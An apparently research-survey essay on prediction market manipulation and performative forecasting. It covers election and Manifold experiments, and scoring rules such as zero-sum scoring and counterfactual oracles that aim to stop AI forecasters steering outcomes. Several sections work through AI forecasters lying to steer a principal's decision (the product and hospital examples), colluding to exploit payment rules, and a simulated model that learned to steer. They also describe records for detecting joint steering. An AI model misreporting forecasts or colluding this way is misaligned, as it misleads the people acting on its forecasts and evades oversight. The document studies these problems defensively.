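*Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) describes laboratory markets in an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest were told the other, so the traders had enough information between them to identify the payout, but no single trader did. In some sessions, some traders earned extra money if prices were high. Prices were just as accurate in those sessions because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea and Porter, 2008) describes a later experiment in which some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast after seeing the price. Those traders tried to mislead the observers, but the observers' forecasts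 got no worse.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, looked for lasting damage from manipulation in real election markets. New Yorkers, including party operatives, bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, New Yorkers bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing. They also studied two sudden price drops in 2004 for a contract on George W. Bush's re-election at TradeSports, an online exchange.

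Nobody knows what those prices would have done otherwise, so Rhode and Strumpf also made eleven planned trades of their own in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. They used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate each trade would favour. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2 per cent of all the money traded.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where users bet with play money that they could convert into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. This opened a gap of 10 points between the average price in the markets they pushed up and the average in those they pushed down.

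| Market | Initial movement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New York, alleged manipulation of presidential odds | About 3.5 points | Within the earlier range by the second day |
| Iowa, eleven planned trades | About 4 per cent of the price | Half gone within 2 hours, all gone within 12 |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | 13 points | No longer detectable after about an hour |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | 44 points | No longer detectable after 5 minutes |
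| Manifold, 817 markets | Gap of 10 points | 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, 5.6 after 60 days |

Rhode and Strumpf concluded that manipulating such markets for more than a short time is difficult and expensive, but Rasooly and Rozzi concluded that prediction markets can be manipulated. Part of the disagreement is statistical, since eleven trades are too few to rule out a small lasting effect. The markets were also very different. The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost them more than 200 units of play money to move, worth about two dollars in donations. Within a week, the gap created by the push closed by about 51 per cent in markets with any trading in the 24 hours before it, and by about 19 per cent in the rest, which were the majority.

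How far a trade moves the price probably matters too. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their 5-point trades worked because the new prices still looked plausible. A fall of 44 points in three minutes looks like an attack. The Iowa experiment offers some support for this. It had two kinds of contract on the same election, one on who would get the most votes and one on vote shares. When the researchers traded in only one kind, the price of the other hardly moved, so other traders don't seem to have treated the trade as news. When they traded in both, as someone with inside information would, the effect lasted about a day.

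Rasooly and Rozzi found the same problem when they repeated their experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They spent $15.72 per market on average to move prices by 4 points. Other traders again undid part of the change, but the two groups of prices still differed six days later. Neither study shows what would happen in the largest markets of 2026, but Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts that a shift of a given size would last longer there, because traders would have to risk more money to reverse it.

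### Informed traders, and when they make things worse

A manipulator who pushes the price of a contract worth 60 cents down to 50 cents is offering everyone else an expected profit of 10 cents. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses this incentive to explain how manipulation can make prices more accurate, on average, than they would be without it. In the paper's model, other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they correct for the average target, so that average has no effect on the price. The manipulator's trades still vary unpredictably, which raises the profits of anyone who knows the true odds, so more traders have reason to do research.

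To correct a wrong price, traders need some way of knowing it is wrong, enough money to trade, and the willingness to wait for the contract to pay. On Manifold, many seem to have treated the price as evidence. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting website, lost 47 per cent of the artificial gap in a week, compared with 23 per cent for the others, although the difference was only borderline significant. Readers can also lose out by distrusting a price that is sound. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers in an experiment made too little use of market prices when they merely suspected manipulation.

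All of this assumes that the event has a probability that doesn't depend on the market price, which isn't true of a bank run. Suppose depositors at the bank from the earlier example watch the price of a contract on a run, and the price is 0.55. If a manipulator pushes it to 0.58, the true probability becomes about 0.575, so informed traders sell and the price starts to fall. But if the manipulator pushes it to 0.65, the true probability becomes about 0.66, and informed traders should buy. Their buying frightens more depositors, which justifies a still higher price, until the market reaches 0.9. Informed traders, who would correct a manipulated price in an election market, would here push it further in the manipulator's direction, and the final price would be perfectly calibrated.

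The evidence from election markets is therefore less reassuring about performative forecasts than it seems. Prices in those markets returned to their old levels, presumably because voters hardly reacted to them. There is little direct evidence on whether odds sway voters, and political scientists still disagree about whether a lead in the polls helps or hurts a candidate.

### Being paid to change the event

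A trader who holds 10,000 one-dollar contracts gains $100, on average, for every percentage point they add to the probability of the event. If adding a point costs less than $100, the trader can expect to profit by doing so. A forecaster who holds no contracts has a similar stake in the outcome. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who reports probability p scores 4p − 2 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a report of 0.3, the difference is −0.8, so the forecaster is better off if the event doesn't happen.

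Suppose an engineer thinks a product has a 30 per cent chance of launching on time. Reporting 0.3 earns 0.58 on average, but sabotaging the launch and reporting 0 earns 1. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study "principal-aligned" payment schemes, which never reward such behaviour. The principal is whoever pays for the forecasts and cares about the result.

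For a single forecaster, a bonus can solve the problem. If the company adds 2 points whenever the launch succeeds, an engineer who honestly reports a probability q expects

q² + (1 − q)² + 2q = 2q² + 1

This rises with q from 0 to 1, so the engineer never gains by making success less likely. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the engineer still does best by reporting honestly. But the bonus is twice the highest possible score, and the company has to pay it to everyone who could sabotage the launch.

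Many company markets use a market scoring rule, which pays each trader their own score minus the score of the previous price. The intermediate scores cancel when these payments are added up, so the company's total cost has a fixed limit however many people trade. Shi and colleagues prove that this saving is largely incompatible with good incentives. With n participants, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay out roughly n times as much as one that isn't principal-aligned.

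Forecasters' existing preferences about how to act can sometimes solve the problem more simply. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two colleagues who bet on their own project and decide each week how hard to work. If, apart from the bets, they prefer either working hard or slacking off by an amount within a certain range, they forecast honestly and work as they would have without the market. This doesn't always help the employer, since people who would have slacked off still do. If they have no preference, the bets can affect both their work and their honesty.

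### Two traders who decide the outcome

*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, presents the formal model closest to joint steering. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion about something, such as whether a teacher is good. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then both vote. The contract pays the average of their votes, which is 0, ½ or 1. Students at one university traded in real markets of this type, betting on the ratings that they and their classmates would give instructors.

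Take a quadratic market scoring rule and a starting price of 0.5. If Alice moves the price down to 0.25, Bob can see that she will vote 0, because a low outcome now earns her more. He has two sensible responses:

- He can also vote 0 and move the price to 0. The outcome is 0, and he earns 0.0625.
- He can vote 1 and move the price back to 0.5. The outcome is ½, and he again earns 0.0625.

At 0.25 the other trader is indifferent between going along with Alice and opposing her, and in the equilibrium he goes along. If she had gone any lower, opposing her would have earned him more. She earns 0.1875, three quarters of the total profit. The final price is exactly right, but it need not reflect either trader's opinion of the teacher.

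Alice and Bob coordinate without talking, repetition or threats, because Bob can infer from Alice's trade which outcome she is aiming for. This can happen even when Bob is unlikely to trade. Chakraborty and Das assume that if he doesn't trade, he votes honestly. In one of their examples, where Alice thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Bob has a low opinion, she makes an informative forecast only if he is at least 95 per cent likely to stay out of the market. Otherwise, she moves the price to a preset level and invites him to follow. If there are also voters who never trade, the pair no longer fully control the outcome, and the price again reflects some of their information.

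Alice and Bob take their profit from whoever runs the market. On an ordinary exchange, traders' winnings come from other traders, which changes the kind of event they profit most from causing. A thousand dollars buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents but only about 1,100 at 90 cents. Ignoring the effect of the purchase on the price, the buyer of the 10-cent contracts gains nine times as much from each percentage point added to the event's probability. A trader therefore gains most by causing an event that others thought unlikely, whereas forecasters paid for accuracy gain by making likely events likelier. Cases of traders rigging events are therefore evidence that people respond to what they stand to gain, but not that accuracy scores would push events towards certainty.

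### Words on an earnings call

Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on which words would come up in the 30 October 2025 earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. According to DL News, he said he was adding them "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the bets totalled $84,000.

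The people who had bet on those words won, and some thanked him. Nothing about Coinbase's business had made the words more likely. Armstrong didn't need to hold a bet to change the result. He had about as much influence over it as anyone can have over an event, because he only had to know about the market and say five extra words.

The TradeSports case of 2004 shows a less direct route, in which a false price reaches the public through the news even if traders correct it within minutes. One trader's sales caused the 44-point fall of 15 October. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that buying the contracts back immediately would have lost the trader over a tenth of the money. But the trade involved only about $20,000 and was reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. A commentator at the time accused the trader of trying to swing the election to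 John Kerry. The motive is unproven, and there is no evidence that the trade moved voters.

Regulators have concentrated on contracts whose outcome one person can decide. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that in September 2026, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission told exchanges they presume that contracts on whether someone will say a word or attend an event are open to manipulation. Exchanges must now make a stronger case to list one. A month later, the Securities and Exchange Commission was watching for insider trading and fraud, particularly in contracts on company earnings, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026). *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) had described in June how the exchanges were trying to curb insider trading themselves.

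*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures trading, covers event contracts on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Act's rules are aimed at people who trade. An AI forecaster that holds no contracts and only publishes a forecast would probably fall outside most of them, even if the forecast changed the event.

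### How far AI forecasters meet the conditions

By late 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. In September, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was also small in the spring 2026 contest, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

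AI forecasters began using prediction markets so recently that older comparisons of the two are misleading. In a February master's thesis, *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, Halldórsson (2026) found that Polymarket's prices were more accurate than every language model tested, at every level of trading. Combining the models' forecasts with the market's sometimes matched the market's accuracy, but that result did not hold up on new questions.

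Skill helps a forecaster steer outcomes because people are more likely to act on forecasts from a source with a good record. But contest results don't measure how many depositors, voters or managers changed their plans because of a forecast. There also seem to be no reliable public figures for how much of the trading on prediction markets is done by AI systems. Counting automated accounts wouldn't show how many form their own forecasts, because those would look much the same from outside as accounts that only execute a person's orders.

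One can estimate how an artificial change in price might affect an event. On Manifold, 56 per cent of the initial gap remained after 60 days. If that held for a 5-point push, about 2.8 points would remain. If each of those points raised the probability of the event by 0.4 points, as in the milder example from the forecasting game, the event would become about 1.1 points more likely. The true response is presumably much weaker for most elections and economic statistics, but it could be far stronger for a speech whose author has seen the odds.

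Similarity between forecasters is better documented, though for models that are now old. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to forecast stock returns from past ones. It expected recent trends to continue, but they tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse. For the whole market, GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The three models extrapolated in similar ways, although different companies had trained them separately. Instructions to avoid this bias reduced it by at most about 30 per cent.

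If the errors of ten such forecasters had a correlation of 0.7 with one another, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only 27 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for independent forecasters. However, the correlation figures describe how similar the forecasts were, not their errors. They also don't show that the models would steer outcomes in the same way. That depends on how likely one model would be to change its strategy if another did, and two models can make the same mistake about stocks without any such link.

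Copying market prices would make AI forecasters' predictions more alike. Early in 2026, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy had good reason to copy them, since the market was usually more accurate. It isn't publicly known how often AI forecasters do this. If many of them treat the price as evidence, they will be slow to correct a wrong price, like the traders on Manifold. They could also keep a self-fulfilling price in place without meaning to.

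Of the conditions for settling on self-fulfilling predictions, today's AI forecasters most clearly lack a shared interest in predictable events. Contests rank forecasters against one another, so an event that becomes easier to forecast also helps a forecaster's rivals. On an exchange, one trader's profit is another's loss. The shared interest would be strongest if a company or government paid several AI forecasters for their own accuracy and acted on their combined forecast. The same systems would then also answer similar questions month after month, which would provide the repetition.

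### What records would reveal joint steering

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a case of AI forecasters jointly steering an event. This is weaker evidence against such cases than it sounds, because most forecasting sites keep only a list of published forecasts and outcomes, and nobody could detect joint steering from that list alone.

The most useful addition to the record would be forecasts that nobody outside saw. A sponsor could ask the same forecasters about many similar events, publish the forecasts for a random half and seal the rest. If the events with published forecasts happened 68 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, the sponsor would need about 560 events in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would establish that the forecasts influence the events. To find out whether the forecasters were using this influence,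 the sponsor could tell them in advance which forecasts it would publish and see whether they answered differently.

In the milder example, an honest forecaster reports 0.6 whether or not it expects publication. When they expect publication, two equal forecasters who each exploit only their own influence report 0.65, and two who exaggerate together report 0.8. The size of the change would therefore help the sponsor distinguish joint steering from individual steering, if it had a fair estimate of the response function. Forecasters who had settled on one of the bank's predictable fixed points would be harder to catch because their published forecasts would be correct. The sponsor could detect them if banks whose forecasts were sealed had different outcomes.

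Rasooly and Rozzi's method could test whether market prices affect events, by comparing how often the event happened after an upward push to the price and after a downward one. Their own sample is far too small for this. If prices in the two groups differed by 7 points on average, and each point changed the event's probability by 0.4 points, the event rates would differ by 2.8 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 5,000 markets in each group.

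Investigators would also need to know which model and version produced each report, what prices and rival forecasts the model had been given, and whether one owner ran several of the accounts. Exchanges hold some of this information and AI developers hold the rest. Investigators would need logs of the systems' other actions too, because a system that can send messages or place orders could change an event in ways its forecasts don't reveal. The models' written reasoning might help, but the pricing experiments suggest that if it didn't mention coordination, that would be weak evidence that none occurred.

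## Paying forecasters only for beating each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto proposes rewarding AI forecasters only for doing better than their rivals, much as forecasting contests rank their entrants. Each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. This is called zero-sum scoring because the rewards always add up to zero. Hudson also has the forecasters predict what would happen after each action open to the principal, the person asking for advice, rather than what will happen.

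### Why one forecaster is not enough

Asking about each action separately solves only part of the problem. If a forecast already assumes a particular response, that response can't make it any more or less true. But the principal takes only one action, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts about the other actions were right.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In an example with their numbers, a company can launch either product A, which has a 50 per cent chance of success, or product B, which has a 25 per cent chance, and it launches whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company launches A, and the forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead gives A only a 20 per cent chance and B its honest 25 per cent, the company launches B. The forecaster then expects a better score, −0.56, because a likely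 failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. The company has launched the worse product and will never learn that the forecast for A was false.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster reveals the best action.

The conference version of *Joint Scoring Rules* gives a medical example. A hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecaster that gives a single number scores best by saying exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough for the hospital to withhold the care. If the hospital asks for two forecasts, one for each treatment, the forecaster can truthfully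 say 90 per cent without extra care and falsely say 95 per cent with it, so the hospital again withholds the care. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster gets 0.82, compared with 0.68 for telling the truth.

Earlier research offers two solutions. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that the principal can choose at random, with some chance of taking every action, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If an action with a 1 per cent chance is taken, the score is multiplied by a hundred. Every forecast then carries the same weight on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the odds of each action. But the hospital would have to withhold care from some patients at random. The other method is to pay the forecaster according to how good the result is for the principal, which requires the principal to assign a number to every possible result.

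Decision markets have the same problem. These are prediction markets with separate contracts for each possible action, and the organiser cancels all trades on the actions not taken. A trader can push down the price of a contract that pays out if a good policy succeeds, and if the government then rejects that policy, the trader gets the money back.

### Subtracting the rivals' score

Hudson's main theorem concerns two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. The principal chooses between actions by comparing the most favourable forecast for each, whoever made it. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all the forecasters are honest about that action.

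The proof is easiest to follow with two forecasters. Either can guarantee itself a payment of zero by giving the same forecasts as its rival. Since the payments add up to zero, each must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. The proof then shows that if either forecaster lies in a way that matters, one of them could earn more than zero, so the lie can't be part of an equilibrium.

In the two-product example, now with the quadratic score, both forecasters might exaggerate B's chance of success, putting it at 60 per cent. The company launches B, and each forecaster expects a net score of zero. If one of them corrects its forecast to 25 per cent, the company still launches B because it goes by the more favourable forecast. The honest forecaster then expects to beat its rival by 0.245.

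Suppose both say that A has only a 20 per cent chance. The company launches B, and both again expect zero. If one of them says 50 per cent instead, the company launches A, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.18. The original lie worked for a single forecaster because B's outcome was easier to predict, but that gives no advantage over a rival who finds B just as easy to predict.

A principal might reasonably not want to ignore every forecast except the most hopeful one. Hudson shows that acting on the average also works with two forecasters, provided that the principal's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, it can fail. Suppose A really has a 90 per cent chance of success and B an 80 per cent chance, and all three forecasters give the correct figure for B but say that A will certainly fail. If one of them changes its forecast for A, the average for A can rise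 only to 33 per cent. Even if that forecaster also says that B will certainly fail, the average for B is still 53 per cent. The company therefore launches B, and since no forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts alone, all three can keep giving the false forecast for A.

Two of the three forecasters could expose it together. If both report 90 per cent for A and zero for B, the company launches A, and each of them gains 0.81 at the third's expense. Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if we count only *strong* equilibria, in which no group can gain by changing its reports together. Cooperation between forecasters helps the principal here, because they all know the truth and can profit only by revealing it.

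A further theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring can do this, among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike. If honest forecasters earned more after one action than after another, they would have a reason to lie about which was better, so their pay has to be the same whatever the odds. The conference version allows an extra payment that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create such incentives by accident.

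Forecasters are guaranteed to be honest only about the action the principal takes. Their forecasts about other actions can be wrong, but not so wrong that a rival could profit by getting the principal to take the misdescribed action. The actions also need to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what the diner orders there. Listing every dish at every restaurant would produce a huge number of actions, but the principal can search them by repeatedly asking which half contains the best one, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

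### Training with and without zero-sum scoring

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights simulated the world by assigning probabilities to the outcomes for each situation and action. The simulated principal had random preferences and usually took the action that looked best.

Hudson let the training signal pass through the principal's choice of action, which ordinary training treats as fixed, so the model also learned how changing its forecasts would change that choice. This directly rewards steering, so the experiment tests whether zero-sum scoring works under strong pressure to steer. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce steering.

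Without zero-sum scoring, the model became the most accurate of all about the actions the principal took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, around the time the principal's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the more wrong a forecast about an action became, the more the model gained by keeping the principal away from that action.

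Hudson tried two versions of zero-sum scoring. In one, the model competed against a copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both versions kept getting more accurate, and the principal's results kept improving too. The advantage of both versions over the model trained without zero-sum scoring was statistically significant.

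A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as removing the reward for it. This is expected, because identical scores cancel out whatever the principal does, leaving only the ordinary incentive to be accurate. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward did, and its accuracy levelled off higher. Its advantage over removing the reward was statistically significant, but its advantage over the identical copy was not. The larger reduction is good evidence that training can undo much of what a model has learned about steering, but it doesn't establish that none of it was left.

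Hudson suspects that dropout worked better because the two forecasts differed. The more accurate forecaster gained if the principal took the action on which they disagreed. This gave it a small incentive to steer the principal toward that action, which brought neglected actions back into use. The incentive helped in the simulation because it drew attention to errors, but it causes trouble when one forecaster is consistently better than another.

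### When the forecast itself moves the event

The newspaper in the bank example publishes a single number and doesn't choose between actions. The figures below come from calculations that add zero-sum scoring to the two earlier examples, not from Hudson's paper.

With two equal forecasters and the quadratic score, the first one's payment is

4 × (second report − first report) × (average report − true probability)

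The forecaster with the lower report therefore wins whenever the true probability is lower than the average report. This works very well in the milder example, where f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The forecaster closer to 0.6 wins, so 0.6 is the best report no matter what the other does. Against a rival who reports 0.8, a report of 0.7 earns 0.036, 0.65 earns 0.045 and 0.6 earns 0.048. Matching reports earn nothing, so the forecasters no longer gain by exaggerating together.

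Zero-sum scoring only partly helps with the bank that has three correct forecasts. A thousand small forecasters can still settle on 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, as they could under ordinary scoring. Everyone now earns zero in each case, so the forecasters no longer have a reason to steer toward a predictable outcome rather than an uncertain one. But they also have no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one, so the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 still depends on habit or chance.

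With only two forecasters, zero-sum scoring has a new problem, because one forecaster can gain by making both forecasts worse. Suppose both report 0.9 and one of them switches to 0. The newspaper publishes their average, 0.45, depositors calm down, and the chance of a run falls to about 0.41. The ordinary scores fall from 0.82 each to 0.17 for the forecaster that switched and 0.04 for its rival. Zero-sum scoring counts only the difference, so the forecaster that switched comes out ahead by 0.13.

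That was good for the depositors only because this bank's tipping point is 0.6. Two forecasters who both report 0.1 cannot profit by spoiling each other's forecasts, because even if one switches to 1, the average rises only to 0.55, which is below the tipping point. At a mirror-image bank with a tipping point of 0.4, the same switch would start a panic, raising the chance of a run from 0.1 to about 0.59, and the forecaster that switched would again win by 0.13.

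Hudson has argued that zero-sum scoring also removes any motive to make the world less predictable, since uncertainty hurts all forecasters equally. That is true when their forecasts are the same, but a forecaster that plans to spoil an outcome can first choose a forecast that will lose less from the uncertainty. A similar objection imagines a forecaster that predicts someone other than the leading candidate will win, then bribes the leader to withdraw. Hudson replies that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. In the bank example, however, the prediction is enough to change the outcome. The forecaster does need a lot of influence, since spoiling a consensus of 0.9 in that example benefits it only if it has at least about 47 per cent of the weight.

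### Colluding against the payment rule

Forecasters can also cheat the principal on events they can't influence, such as rain. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A version of the quadratic score pays each forecaster 1 − (1 − p)² if it rains and 1 − p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability of rain they report.

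| Reports | Total pay if it rains | Total pay if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 (honest) | 1.84 | 2.44 |
| 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 (agreed) | 1.92 | 2.52 |

If the three all report their average, they earn 0.08 more whatever the weather, and they can share the extra so that each gains. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage. They prove that for yes-or-no events, every strictly proper scoring rule allows it whenever the forecasters disagree. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two people who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6. The forecasters needn't know that they are colluding. A website could collect their forecasts, pay them as promised, submit the average on behalf of each and keep the difference. The principal would see a false consensus and couldn't tell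 which forecasters were better.

Zero-sum scoring prevents this when there are just two forecasters, because their total pay is always zero. But Chun and Shachter prove that in larger groups, when each forecaster receives its score minus the group's average, any coalition of two or more can still profit at the expense of those left out. Hudson's rule is the same apart from a constant factor. If the three forecasters above belong to a group of six, their agreement earns them 0.048 in total, and each of the other three loses 0.016.

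This kind of collusion differs from joint exaggeration in who is likely to attempt it. Forecasters built by different companies can profit from averaging their predictions, but copies of one model with the same information can't, because they have no disagreement to hide.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a rule that rules out such guaranteed gains for groups of any size. With m forecasters, each is paid

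own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the rivals' average report) + α × (probability that the rivals' average gave to what happened)

The constant α must be either negative or very large. The first two terms make a coalition's total pay depend only on its average report, and the third ensures that changing this average lowers the total pay in at least one outcome.

Unfortunately, the rule brings back the motive to steer. If three forecasters honestly report a probability q for a yes-or-no event, a short calculation shows that each expects

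(α − 3) × [q² + (1 − q)²]

The part in square brackets is the reward for lopsided odds. It would disappear if α were 3, but for three forecasters α must be below 0 or at least 16. With a negative α, the forecasters would be rewarded for uncertainty. With an α of 16, the reward for predictable events would be thirteen times as large as under ordinary scoring. This fits Hudson's finding that only zero-sum scoring leaves forecasters indifferent. It also suggests that a principal with more than two influential forecasters may have to choose which kind of cheating to prevent.

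The rule in the paper by Freeman and colleagues prevents arbitrage as long as no report comes too close to 0 or 1, but with five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, payments could reach about 10 trillion units. Scaling them down would leave forecasters with almost no incentive when the average report is near one half. Freeman and colleagues find a simpler rule more practical, in which the principal pays each forecaster partly according to whether they put the true outcome above 50 per cent and partly according to the group's median report. Forecasters then never do worse by reporting honestly, but other reports often do just as well.

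In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) proposes pairing forecasters at random after they report and paying each one its score minus its partner's. Edwards concludes that no group can expect to gain by colluding under this scheme. But the proof for random pairs covers only colluders who are paired with each other, and some will usually be paired with outsiders. Averaged over all possible pairings, the payment is the same as under Hudson's rule, so the three forecasters in the group of six would still expect to gain a combined 0.048.

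### Rivals who know different things

Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and much of the criticism concerns what happens when they don't. A rival that knows nothing and answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.5. Subtracting this constant from the better forecaster's score doesn't change its incentives, so it is again rewarded for predictability. Suppose the hospital uses the average of the two forecasts. The better forecaster can claim that 95 per cent of patients will die with extra care. The averages are then 72.5 per cent with the care and 70 per cent without it, so the hospital withholds it. The lie gives the forecaster a net score of 0.32, compared with 0.18 for the truth.

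Smaller gaps in ability matter too. Two systems that predict how much a viewer will enjoy each film might be equally good, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other then gains whenever someone watches *Pulp Fiction*, so it has an incentive to make the alternatives look bad. Hudson hopes that training the two together would close such gaps, but doesn't know how small they must be. Hudson also searched for a long time for a rule that works when forecasters have private information, and doubts that one exists.

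Using two copies of one model, as the experiments did, gives both forecasters the same knowledge and ability, but the copies may treat their reports as linked. A copy that expects the other to match its report will expect a payment of zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to exaggerate or to be accurate. Hudson's argument works only if each copy takes the other's report as given, as causal decision theory recommends, and nobody has a reliable way to make a model reason like that.

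Models may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to their scores. If training leaves both models with some other goal, they could agree to pursue it and split the wins and losses between them. Hudson replies that this requires long-term planning, which models are less likely to develop under zero-sum scoring because they gain nothing by changing the questions they will face later. This reply is fairly weak for systems that have already learned to plan from other tasks.

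Caspar Oesterheld, who led the work on honest performative forecasts described earlier, asked in a public discussion of the proposal whether a simpler arrangement would work. One forecaster recommends an action, and the principal pays it in proportion to how good the outcome is. A second forecaster predicts the outcome of that action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. Both have reason to be honest, even if they know different things.

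Hudson objected that this rewards an AI for maximising the preferences someone states, which is dangerous if they leave something out. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal only has to look at the forecasts and pick one. Oesterheld answered that judging one outcome after it happens is much easier than comparing forecasts that cover a vast number of possible outcomes, and that forecasters would learn to make their forecasts look good to the person comparing them. Oesterheld conceded that zero-sum scoring can serve a wider range of preferences, such as a dislike of risk that no average of good and bad results can express.

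Oesterheld's arrangement seems the better choice for a hospital that can count its surviving patients, because it doesn't depend on two forecasters being equally well informed. It is less suitable where the outcome could change the principal's own judgement, because the forecaster who makes the recommendation would then profit from actions that make the principal easier to please.

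## Rules that leave the forecaster nothing to steer

Zero-sum scoring needs at least two forecasters, and it works best when they know the same things. Other researchers have tried to remove a single forecaster's reward for steering the outcome. They have changed which forecasts earn a reward, how the reward depends on the outcome, what the forecaster predicts, and how it chooses between self-fulfilling answers. Most of them designed their methods for one forecaster, and some of the protections fail when several forecasters use the same design at once.

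### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle. An oracle in this sense is an AI system that can only answer questions. Each question is a separate episode:

1. The oracle gives a forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase it, with a small probability of, say, 1 per cent.
3. If the draw erases the forecast, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
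4. Otherwise the oracle earns nothing and its episode ends. Only then do people read the forecast.

A forecast can change the event if people read it, but the oracle is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads. The oracle therefore does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of two worlds, in which the oracle's reward depends only on the world without readers.

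Suppose the bank from the earlier example has a 0.3 chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle reports 0.3, wherever the fixed points are. But once the newspaper prints that number, the true probability falls to about 0.25.

The gap between forecast and outcome can be larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and the network predicted 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones.

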